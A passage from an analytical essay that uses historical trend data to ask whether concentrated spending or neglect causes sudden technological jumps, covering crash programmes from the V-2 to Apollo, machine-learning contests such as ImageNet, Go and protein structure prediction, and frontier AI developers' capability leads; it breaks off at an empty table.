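The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having weapons like the Paris Gun, and in the 1930s the German army turned to rockets as a replacement. This work produced the V-2, a liquid-fuelled missile that could hit a city about 320 kilometres away. The standard estimate of its cost is about 2 billion marks, or roughly $500 million at the time, which is about a quarter of the cost of the atomic bomb, though some accounts put it above the bomb's. It was still a heavy burden for Germany's smaller economy, and no other government was spending nearly as much on large rockets.

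AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) puts the V-2 about 120 years ahead of trend in the height reached by any man-made object. A test in October 1942 reached 85 kilometres, beating the record of 42.3 kilometres set by the Paris Gun in 1918. A vertical launch in 1944 reached 174.6 kilometres, a further jump of 11 years.

The figure of 120 years assumes that the altitude record had been rising in a straight line, by about 300 metres a year, before the V-2 doubled it 24 years after the Paris Gun. If the record had instead grown by a constant percentage between the balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803 and the Paris Gun, it would have doubled every 45 years, and the V-2 would have been only about 22 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts does not count the V-2 among its ten large and robust jumps.

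The German army wanted range, and altitude was also a by-product. A missile fired for maximum range rises to about a quarter of that range, so a weapon with a range of 320 kilometres had to climb about 80 kilometres. As far as AI Impacts could tell, every altitude record between the balloons of the nineteenth century and the space rockets of the 1950s came from a German military project, because hardly anyone else had a reason to send things so high.

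Like the atomic bomb, the V-2 had few competitors, little prior effort behind it and a sudden concentration of spending, so we cannot tell from it which of the three matters. The V-2 helped Germany little in the war, since each missile carried about a ton of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. This fits Christiano's view that big jumps happen where the results matter little, although rockets mattered a great deal 15 years later.

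### The R-7 and the width of the Atlantic

The Soviet R-7 was the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Its first successful test, in August 1957, caused one of the largest jumps in the survey. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic had been by aeroplane, at 288 knots in 1945. The R-7 could do it at around 10,000 knots, a speed about 500 years ahead of trend.

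The estimate of the missile's speed is uncertain, but this hardly affects the result. The jump would be less than a century only if the R-7's horizontal speed were below 2,314 knots. A ballistic missile that slow would land less than 300 kilometres away, so it could not have crossed the ocean.

This threshold follows from how ballistic missiles work. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and the missile then coasts like a thrown stone. How far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands at a distance of *v*² ÷ *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which requires a speed of

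√(9.8 × 2,600,000) ≈ 5,050 metres per second

About 70% of that speed is horizontal, or roughly 7,000 knots. Grace gives the same figure, which is 24 times the speed of the aeroplane that held the record. Ballistic missiles could not have improved gradually from crossing the Atlantic at 500 knots to crossing it at 800, because a missile at either speed would have fallen into the sea soon after launch.

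Rockets had nevertheless been improving in steps. A V-2 covering 320 kilometres had a horizontal speed of about 2,400 knots, eight times that of the fastest airliner, but this did not count towards the Atlantic record. Soviet engineers began by copying the V-2, and by 1953 they had the R-5, with a range of about 1,200 kilometres. On an exponential trend in range from the V-2 of 1944 to the R-5, the R-7's first long flight, of roughly 6,000 kilometres, came about seven years early. On a trend starting with the Soviet copy of the V-2, which flew about 270 kilometres in 1948, it came less than two years early. Both gaps are shorter than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump.

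Someone watching the new technology's own trend could have foreseen the jump, as with the transatlantic flight of 1919. Grace points out that the jump would not have happened if aeroplanes had improved as quickly as rockets, because aeroplanes would have been crossing the ocean nearly as fast as missiles by the time a missile could cross it.

The United States was also developing an intercontinental missile, the Atlas, which first flew in the same year as the R-7. Both governments spent heavily, although the cost of the Soviet programme is uncertain. If the R-7 had failed, the Atlas would probably have caused a jump of almost the same size a year or two later. The spending affected when a missile could first cross the ocean, but the size of the jump depended mainly on the ocean's width. A third or fourth competitor might have brought that date forward slightly, but its first missile would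 still have needed a speed of about 7,000 knots.

### The hydrogen bomb and Apollo

Some crash programmes began soon after a jump, so any further jump had to exceed a trend that was already steep. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light atoms. The first full test, in November 1952, released as much energy as about 10.4 million tons of TNT, some 500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

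AI Impacts' figures for explosives stop at the early nuclear weapons, so there is no estimate of how many years of progress the hydrogen bomb represented. The first hydrogen bomb weighed about 74 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment and released about 140,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. That was hardly an advance on the best fission bomb. Two weeks later the United States tested a pure fission bomb that weighed about 3.9 tonnes and released the energy of 500,000 tons of TNT, or about 128,000 times as much per kilogram as TNT. The Nagasaki bomb, seven years earlier, had released about 4,500 times as much. But the hydrogen bomb made the largest explosion more than forty times larger at once, so it may count as a jump in total energy.

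Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, was a much bigger effort. President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a study of the economic effects of the space race, puts NASA's budget at $744 million in 1961 and $5.9 billion, or 4.4% of federal spending, in 1966. NASA and its contractors employed about 41,000 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965. The Soviet Union was the only serious rival, and its Moon rocket failed in all four launches.

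Apollo reached its goal in 1969 without much of a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) tracks the greatest height that any person had reached. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, the first by a person in space, was 23 years ahead of trend. Apollo 8, which carried three astronauts around the Moon in 1968, was 5 years ahead, and AI Impacts did not consider even that lead robust. Apollo 8 went more than a thousand times as high as Gagarin, so a lead of only five years means the record had risen extremely fast in between. Gagarin's rocket was adapted from the R-7 missile, so the Soviet Union had paid for much of the larger jump through its missile programme.

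A tiny project had sent objects farther than the Moon 11 years earlier. In October 1957 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to fire centimetre-sized pellets away from the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that after one day they were 864,000 kilometres away, more than twice the distance to the Moon and 35 years ahead of trend. The estimate is uncertain because the pellets carried no instruments. They had no use beyond showing that it could be done. Most of Apollo's cost came from having to bring its crew back alive, which a graph of altitude does not show.

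Kantor and Whalley suggest that Apollo had only a modest effect on trends because winning the space race depended less on inventing entirely new technologies than on combining existing ones and speeding up their development. Surveys of space scientists shortly afterwards suggested that most of NASA's contributions to technology had been incremental. Money can still speed up that kind of work a great deal by funding thousands of improvements at once, but the whole series then arrives earlier, with no single step far ahead of the others.

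### Penicillin and radar

Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, and doctors in Oxford first treated a patient with it in 1941. Short supply limited its use, and AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) quotes an account of the American effort to produce more. In March 1942 a single patient used half the country's stock of American-made penicillin, and in June there was enough for ten people. The government then supported research on growing the mould and planned the drug's distribution, while private companies made it. They had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy in 1944, and by June 1945 they were producing more than 646 billion units a year.

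Production of few products has ever grown as fast as penicillin's, but it started near zero, so there was no earlier trend from which to calculate a jump. AI Impacts looked instead at syphilis, one of the drug's most important uses, and found no jump worth ten or more years of progress in American deaths from the disease. The largest departure from trend was a fall worth five years of progress in about 1940, two years before there was enough penicillin to treat ten patients. Reported cases fell by about 80% over 15 years, and the largest single change, in 1944, was worth only four years of progress. The data on cases begin in 1941, so the trend before that change is very short.

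The main reason is that doctors already had an effective treatment. A year-long course of arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of the people who completed it, but perhaps only a quarter did, because it needed many injections and had serious toxic effects. Penicillin took about eight days, so it saved lives mostly by letting more people finish treatment, and such a change spreads gradually through clinics. A national campaign against syphilis had also begun in 1938, which may explain some of the early fall in deaths.

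Deaths from infected wounds might show a larger effect than syphilis does, because the wartime programme mainly aimed to treat wounded soldiers. But doctors had been using sulpha drugs against many of the same infections since the 1930s, so the comparison would again be with a treatment that worked fairly well.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of America's wartime research, also paid chemists to try to make penicillin without the mould. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) cites this as a project that failed despite early enthusiasm. No chemist achieved a full synthesis until 1957.

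Radar, which detects aircraft, ships and submarines by bouncing radio waves off them, was another of the agency's main projects. By 1940 the most promising approach was to use microwaves, which allow an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft. American research on microwave radar had stalled before the war, and OSRD set up a large central laboratory for it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Radar made up 6.6% of the patents from OSRD's research, compared with 0.2% of all American patents between 1933 and 1940.

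MIT said in 1946 that five years of work on radar had advanced knowledge in the field by 25 years. By AI Impacts' method, this would be a jump of 20 years. But MIT was describing its own achievement, and its claim was not tied to a particular metric. AI Impacts did not study radar. A test would need yearly figures, such as the range at which the best airborne set could detect a submarine.

Spending on radar was also less concentrated than spending on the bomb, since Britain, Germany and other countries had their own radar programmes. One of the most important advances came from two physicists at the University of Birmingham, who in early 1940 built the cavity magnetron, a device that produced far more microwave power than earlier ones. Britain gave it to the Americans later that year, and they used their funding to turn it into working equipment very quickly. If radar did make a sudden jump,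 both the discovery and the spending contributed.

### Programmes that missed their goals

In 1971 President Nixon called for the same kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" against cancer. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and the budget of the National Cancer Institute roughly tripled within five years, before allowing for inflation. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It then fell gradually, by about a third over the next three decades, partly because fewer people smoked and partly because of earlier detection and better treatment.

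The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983, was meant to protect the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The government spent about $30 billion on it over the next decade but never built the system. No other country was attempting this on a similar scale, so the effort was at least as concentrated as the one that produced the atomic bomb.

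These failures suggest that concentrated spending works best once scientists know roughly what to build. By 1942 physicists had good reason to think a chain reaction would work, and in 1961 engineers knew the physics of flying to the Moon. In 1971 biologists had not yet identified the genes whose mutations drive human cancers, and even with more money they could not have known which experiments would lead to a cure. Cancer is also many diseases, so there was no single threshold to cross.

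Governments consider how ready a technology is when they choose projects, which makes it harder to separate the effect of money from that of readiness. Gross and Sampat report that OSRD's first condition for any project was that it help win the war, and that technical feasibility also affected which projects got scarce researchers. The agency gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rocketry, which it saw as a weapon for future wars. Germany made nearly the opposite choice and built the V-2. In both countries, the state of the science attracted the money and also accounted for some of the jump that followed.

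### Faster growth without a jump

A crash programme can also change how fast a field improves for decades afterwards without putting it far ahead of trend in any one year. For example, a field that had been growing by 3% a year and grows by 4.5% after a programme will be about 43% larger after 25 years than it would have been. No single year would look unusual, so AI Impacts would not record a jump.

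Before the war, the US government had paid for very little outside research. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed 2,254 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. The economists Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one area of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded research, then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in more and less heavily funded clusters.

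Patenting in the heavily funded clusters followed the same trend as in the others until 1940. It then surged, fell back when the war ended, and began to grow faster in the 1950s. Relative to prewar levels, a cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents, or about one and a half percentage points of extra growth a year over the 25 years after the war.

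In Middlesex County the number of communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to its earlier level, and by 1965 was more than ten times as high as before the war. The wartime surge was a sudden concentration of effort that ended with the contracts. Gross and Sampat attribute the later growth mainly to firms and inventors whom the wartime work attracted to the area, and who then attracted others. They found that patents building directly on OSRD inventions, patents by OSRD's own contractors, and continued government funding did not explain it.

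Their main worry was that OSRD might have picked places and technologies that were about to grow anyway. They argue that it chose projects for military reasons and paid little attention to postwar demand, and the matching trends before 1940 support them. But the effect came entirely from counties that were already among the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s, so the money seems to have worked only where a lot of invention was already happening. Patenting also declined after the war in some lightly funded clusters, which suggests that part of the difference came from research moving between places. Relocation probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD supported.

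Kantor and Whalley found much smaller effects from the space race. Comparing places with and without NASA contracts would be misleading, since NASA looked for firms that were already good at the relevant work. They therefore used declassified CIA reports to find out which technologies the Soviet space programme needed, and searched American patents from before 1958 for similar ones. From these patents they identified which industries in which counties were well suited to space work before NASA existed. They then compared space industries with other industries, before and after 1958, in counties that had been more and less suited to space work. Their data cover 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

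Manufacturing grew more in places suited to space work. In a 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley estimated that each dollar of NASA contracts added about $1.60 to local manufacturing output, both during the space race and afterwards, which is similar to what other research finds for ordinary government spending. If NASA's technologies had spread locally, neighbouring firms should have become more productive, but they detected no such increase. They warned that the estimate is probably too low because it leaves out universities, NASA's own research centres and everything outside manufacturing.

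Kantor and Whalley called the economic effects on the space industries "meaningful" in the draft of *Moonshot*, but "only modest" in the version published in the American Economic Review (Kantor and Whalley, 2025). When Florida State University (2026) publicised the work, Kantor said the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were much narrower than people often assume.

The two studies do not contradict each other, since one counts patents and the other mostly measures factory output. Their results may also differ because of the technologies involved. OSRD put money into electronics when the field was young and had many uses outside the military, while much of NASA's money went to spacecraft and rockets, which had few other buyers. The space race therefore looks like a case where very concentrated spending achieved its goal and changed little else. NASA's budget fell by more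 than half by the mid-1970s, and for more than fifty years nobody travelled farther from Earth than the Apollo astronauts had.

### Concentration and outcome

In the table, "concentration" is a rough judgement of how much of the total effort towards the goal the largest state controlled. "Serious rivals" are other states or independent groups with large resources.

| Programme | Rise in spending | Concentration | Serious rivals | Result |
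|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | From $15 million over about two years to $2.5 million a day | Very high | Almost none by 1943 | Jump of about 7,000 years in energy per kilogram |
| V-2 | From small experiments to a total of about $500 million | Very high | None | Jump of 120 years in altitude, or about 22 on an exponential trend |
| R-7 | Large, but uncertain | Moderate | One | Jump of about 500 years in transatlantic delivery speed, but under 10 in missile range |
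| Hydrogen bomb | Large, within an existing nuclear programme | High | One | Little gain in energy per kilogram over the best fission bombs |
| Penicillin | Large | High, but spread over many firms | Few | No jump in syphilis deaths |
| Radar | Large | Moderate | Several | No measured trend |
| Apollo | Eightfold in five years | High | One | Jump of 5 years in human altitude |
| War on Cancer | Threefold in five years | Moderate | Many | Missed its goal; gradual decline in deaths after 1991 |
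| Strategic Defense Initiative | About $30 billion in a decade | Very high | None | Missed its goal |

Among the very highly concentrated programmes, two produced jumps and one failed completely. The R-7 caused a larger jump than the V-2, even though two states were racing each other, and Apollo caused almost no jump, although it cost far more than Gagarin's flight. Performance thresholds explain these results better than concentration does. The atomic bomb and the R-7 had to perform far above the old trend to be useful at all, while penicillin and radar could be useful in weak or scarce early forms.

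The table probably overstates how likely crash programmes are to cause jumps, because people remember the ones that succeeded. Gross and Sampat describe radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb as the most memorable achievements of OSRD's 2,254 contracts, while hardly anyone has heard of the attempt to synthesise penicillin. The jumps measured by AI Impacts come from a similarly biased sample. The rows are also not independent, since Soviet engineers developed their missiles from the V-2, and German engineers who had worked on it helped to build the rocket that went to the Moon. A fairer sample would start from government budgets and include every programme whose funding rose at least fivefold in five years, whether or not it succeeded.

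## Sudden gains in machine-learning contests

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, often measure progress through public contests, where every team attempts the same task and is scored on the same test. One team leapt far ahead of its rivals in image recognition in 2012, in the board game Go between 2015 and 2017, and in predicting protein shapes in 2020. The gradualist argument seems to imply smaller steps, since many people were trying to improve the same score.

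### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 researchers held an annual contest in which programs had to choose which of 1,000 categories a photograph showed, after learning from about 1.2 million of the photographs. Because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, programs could make five guesses about each test image, and an error meant that all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), written by the contest's organisers, lists every team's results from the first five years.

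| Year | Teams | Best error rate | Second-best error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | 7.3% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a program now called AlexNet. Their rivals used hand-designed formulas to describe the edges, textures and colours in each photograph, then trained a fairly simple program to sort the descriptions into categories. AlexNet learned the whole process from the raw pixels. It was a convolutional neural network, in which layers of simple units scan an image for patterns and later layers combine the patterns that earlier ones find, and it had 60 million adjustable numbers. The team made training practical by running it on graphics cards. They also used a new technique called dropout,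 which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on memorising particular images.

AI Impacts nevertheless found no jump of more than ten years. Only the results of 2010 and 2011 were available as a trend, and between them the best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points. In raw error rates, the jump is therefore

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

The raw error rate is a doubtful measure, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore also reports a jump of 4 years for the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years for its reciprocal.

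These small figures are weak evidence that progress was gradual. By the raw error rate, even a perfect program would have been only 9.75 years ahead of trend, so no entry could have produced a ten-year jump. By the logarithmic measure, AlexNet would have needed an error rate below 10% to make one, which nobody reached until 2014. Results in a young contest tend to improve quickly, which leaves little room for a jump by this measure.

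In the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests, the second-best program made about 20% more errors than the winner. In 2012 it made 60% more errors than the winner, AlexNet, and the teams in second, third and fourth place were within a percentage point of one another. The gap between first and second shrank to 11% in 2013, when the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks, and to 9% in 2014.

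AlexNet cut the best error rate by 36%, and the winners of the next two years cut it by a further 29% and 43%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%, and 2.25% in 2017, when the classification contest ended. Like the first copper-oxide superconductor, AlexNet started a faster trend and drew many more people into the field. This resembles Christiano's account of an innovation that turns into an industry, and in 2021 he cited AlexNet as a prototype that had changed people's views very quickly.

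AlexNet did not win the 2012 ImageNet contest by outspending its rivals. Three people trained it in about a week on two consumer graphics cards, which any of their rivals could have afforded. The contest was also fairly small, with only six teams entering that year. Image recognition had decades of research behind it, and researchers were already using convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. But few people working on photographs thought that large neural networks were the way forward, and before ImageNet there were too few labelled photographs to train them well.

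### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory. A weaker player can begin with several extra stones as a handicap. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, so players measure differences in strength in stones. Programs and players also have Elo ratings, which depend on who beats whom. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

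Before 2015, Go programs improved by about one stone a year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found this pace in several sets of records, though individual years varied. In one series of matches against strong young players, the handicap that the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but did not change in another three years.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, a London company Google had bought the year before, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then generalised the method in AlphaZero, which also learned chess.

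Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the size of AlphaGo's advance in September 2021. Christiano started from a trend of one stone a year. The best programs had reached about amateur 4 or 5 dan, the level of a strong club player, in 2012. He estimated that the 2015 AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to faster hardware during play. By this estimate, the first AlphaGo was roughly on trend. The larger surprise was the later gain of about eight more stones by the program he called AlphaZero.

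He revised his estimate of the jump several times during the conversation. He started with about six years, or five to be cautious, and then redid the sum in Elo points. DeepMind's figures put its best program about 3,200 points above the system of 2012, and he thought that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years

He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during play, and a further amount because games between versions of the same program exaggerate their differences in strength. That left seven to nine years. His final best guess was about ten years, which is right at AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump.

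Yudkowsky distrusted measuring Go progress in stones. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like if measured in pawn handicaps, and whether professional ranks were closer together in stones than in Elo. He worried that somebody had looked back and found a measure that made the leap seem predictable. He thought going from amateur 5 dan to the top professional level in four years was an enormous advance, and he doubted that programs had been 5 dan under normal conditions. Christiano answered that by a stone he had meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress had existed before AlphaGo.

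A rough calculation shows that Yudkowsky was right to worry about handicap stones. A speaker in *go lives*, a conversation Lantz published, says that FineArt, a later Go program, wins about 90% of casual games against professionals even when it gives them two stones. That suggests the best programs are perhaps three stones stronger than professionals. If a top professional equals an amateur 9 dan, programs gained about seven or eight stones between 2012 and 2017, which is two or three years ahead of a trend of one stone a year. The same advance therefore amounts to about ten years in Elo points but less than three in handicap stones. Elo is the better measure of who wins, and Christiano's final figure relied on it, so the objection does not lower his estimate.

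Christiano explained the jump by the lack of earlier investment in Go, and the record supports him. In 2013, two years before AlphaGo, Grace noted that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs. At an event in November 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui. The 2016 paper describing AlphaGo had twenty authors, so its team was far larger than that of any earlier Go program.

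DeepMind had one wealthy competitor. Facebook was also building a Go program with convolutional networks, which Go programmers had begun to try in 2014. But the paper on Facebook's program had only two authors, and the program was much weaker than AlphaGo. A count of large companies working on Go would have included both, even though DeepMind was making a far greater effort.

### Computer chess

Progress in computer chess was much smoother. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has long rated programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. In these ratings, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Grace's earlier report put the gain at about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007.

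The largest departure was a jump of four years in 2008. The association moved to faster computers at about the same time as a new version of Rybka, then the leading program, came out. Two other rating lists also jumped around then without a change in hardware, so the new software must have contributed. So one strong program could still pull ahead of a field with many experienced competitors, though by much less than in Go.

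Chess programmers had tried more ideas over a longer period than Go programmers, partly because there was a commercial market for their programs. But chess programs also improved steadily as hardware did, because faster computers let them look further ahead. According to computer-go.info, Go programs could make little use of extra speed between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method allowed them to. Chess programs might therefore have improved smoothly even if few people had worked on them.

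AlphaZero provides a more direct comparison, because DeepMind applied the same method to chess and Go. In 2017 it won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest existing programs. This is a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the earlier rate, compared with about ten years in Go. Since DeepMind's money, staff and hardware were similar in the two cases, the difference must have another cause, and prior effort can explain it, because chess programmers had already found more of the available improvements.

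The comparison has weaknesses. Chess players objected that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, which would make the true lead smaller. Top chess programs also draw most of their games, which limits how large an Elo lead can get. The comparison is still the best evidence from these contests that prior effort matters, because it holds concentrated spending roughly constant.

### Protein structure

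A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to compute it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction). *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Competitors typically have three weeks to submit predictions. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of a protein's main atoms that a prediction places within a given distance of their correct positions, averaged over distances of one, two, four and eight ångströms (an ångström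 is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, where nearly a hundred groups competed. The assessors ranked groups by adding up how many standard deviations above the average each one scored on each protein. On the hardest proteins, DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the second group 36.6. At CASP14 in 2020, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, the redesigned AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 across all proteins and the second group 92.1, with 145 other entries competing. The winner's score rose from 1.4 times the runner-up's to 2.6 times, though the first ratio covers only the hardest proteins.

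These totals measure how unusual a result was, not how accurate. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in quality to laboratory structures. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that DeepMind's lead came while its competitors were also making major improvements.

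AI Impacts did not study protein structure, but its method can be applied roughly to the winners' median scores on the hardest proteins. These stayed at or below about 40 in the decade to 2016, reached almost 60 in 2018, and were 87 in 2020. If the old trend was one point a year, which is probably higher than the true rate, the 2018 result was about 17 years early and the 2020 result a further 26. A trend based only on 2016 to 2018 would make the 2020 result just one year early.

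Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who had worked on the problem for more than a decade, was surprised mainly by DeepMind's second entry. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he wrote that the first had been faster but still within the usual bounds of academic progress, and that the second was very different. The machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that he had not expected such results until much later. His reaction shows that the jump was not just a product of how one draws the trend line.

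DeepMind had much greater resources than a university laboratory. Its paper on AlphaFold 2 had 34 authors, many of whom worked on the system full time for years, alongside engineers who were expert in large neural networks. Most academic groups consisted of a professor and a few students, who also had to publish papers. Training the final system took about eleven days on hardware that DeepMind compared to 100 to 200 graphics processors. This was modest for a large technology company but more than most of DeepMind's competitors could use. DeepMind and its competitors could all learn from the same public archive of about 170,000 protein structures, the product of decades of laboratory work.

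Competitors caught up quickly once they knew what was possible. In July 2021, about seven months after the contest, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code. DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but most of the leading groups there built on AlphaFold 2. They improved only a little on its results for single proteins, because there was not much left to gain, and considerably more on its results for groups of proteins that bind together. Results for single proteins again changed little in 2024.

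Protein structure is a harder case for Christiano than Go, because he expects important areas to attract investment early. Predicting protein shapes mattered to biology long before 2020, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Drug companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research, and AlQuraishi complained after CASP13 that they had let an outsider beat them on a problem that mattered far more to them than to Google's parent company. Christiano could reply that not knowing a protein's shape rarely holds up a new drug, so predicting it may have had less commercial than scientific value. That is plausible, since AlphaFold has not yet caused a visible jump in the number of new medicines, but it treats commercial value as the only measure of importance.

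### Entrants and spending

The number of teams in a contest is a poor measure of how much effort has gone into it. If a hundred university groups each put two person-years into a round and a company assigns thirty people to it for two years, the company provides 60 of the 260 person-years. That is 23% of the total, but thirty times as much as any other team provides. The difference matters when the work is hard to divide, because a hundred small groups cannot easily combine their efforts into one large, complicated system.

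The groups may also duplicate each other's work. In 2012 the second- and third-placed ImageNet teams both summarised their photographs with the same mathematical technique. Dasgupta and Maskin found that rivals tend to choose similar projects, and contests probably strengthen this tendency because copying last year's winner is a safe way to do fairly well.

The cases differ in all of these respects. The table's entries are rough judgements, except for the numbers of teams and the sizes of the gains.

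| Case | Teams | Earlier spending on the task | Winner's resources against rivals' | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012 | 6 | Moderate | Similar | 3 to 6 years |
| Go, 2012 to 2017 | Many small, two corporate | Low | Far greater | About 10 years in Elo |
| Chess, 1984 to 2018 | Many | Moderate | Similar | At most 4 years |
| Protein structure, 2020 | 146 | Moderate, spread thinly | Far greater | About 26 years, or 1 on the latest trend |

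The two largest gains came where one entrant had far more resources than the others. The number of teams does not predict the size of the gain, since the contest with the most teams had the largest jump. Gradualists can fairly argue that it took little money to overtake the field in Go and protein structure, but this argument does not apply to ImageNet, where the winner used an approach that its rivals could have afforded but did not choose.

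All three advances also drew on progress elsewhere. AlexNet depended on graphics cards developed for video games, AlphaGo on networks developed for images, and AlphaFold 2 on a technique from language processing. The cost of applying machine learning to a task was falling very fast even when nobody was working on that task. As in Grace's falling-cost model, neglecting a task even briefly can then leave a large gain to be made. A small contest that can draw on a rapidly improving field is therefore a likely place for a jump.

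### What would count against the claim

As with superconductors, whether a field looks neglected depends on how one defines it. If the field is defined as the winning method, the claim predicts nothing, because a method that surprises everyone has nearly always received little effort. One could reconcile AlexNet with the claim by noting that few people had trained large neural networks on photographs, but the same kind of argument would work for any other jump.

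The claim is testable if "the field" means everyone trying to improve the metric, and if the figures on effort predate the jump. Go meets these conditions fairly well, because Grace described its small teams and amateurs in 2013, but neither she nor anyone else used that description to predict a jump. Protein structure is less clear. An observer in 2016 could have called the field neglected, because budgets were small, or crowded, because about a hundred groups had been competing for years on a problem they considered important.

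A clear counterexample would be a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, on a metric chosen in advance, in a field where several independent groups had each spent at least half as much as the eventual winner for some years. None of these contests qualifies. ImageNet comes closest, since the winner spent no more than its rivals, but the jump was smaller than ten years and the earlier trend was too short to show a larger one. Chess had comparable competitors for decades and never produced such a jump, which supports the claim that few competitors and concentrated investment predict sudden jumps.

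The claim would also be weaker if cheap contests jumped no more often than expensive ones. The three famous jumps cannot settle this, because people remember them for being jumps. Progress was smooth in the Netflix Prize, which was cheap enough for a large company to overwhelm, though none tried. From 2006 to 2009, thousands of small teams competed for $1 million by trying to improve Netflix's film recommendations by 10%. The leaders had improved them by 8.4% after one year and 9.4% after two. The top two teams tied at 10.06%, and the one that had submitted its entry twenty minutes earlier won.

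## Whether progress has been smooth among today's AI developers

DeepMind succeeded at Go and protein structure prediction partly because it could outspend every other team. The companies that build today's most capable AI systems have several rivals with comparable budgets. If neglect makes jumps likely, the general capability of these companies' systems, meaning how well they perform across many kinds of task, should improve in small, predictable steps.

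### The developers and their leads

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from more than fifty tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. In the data Epoch used on 1 September 2026, eight developers had a model within about 7 points of the top score, which is a little over six months of progress at that rate.

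| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
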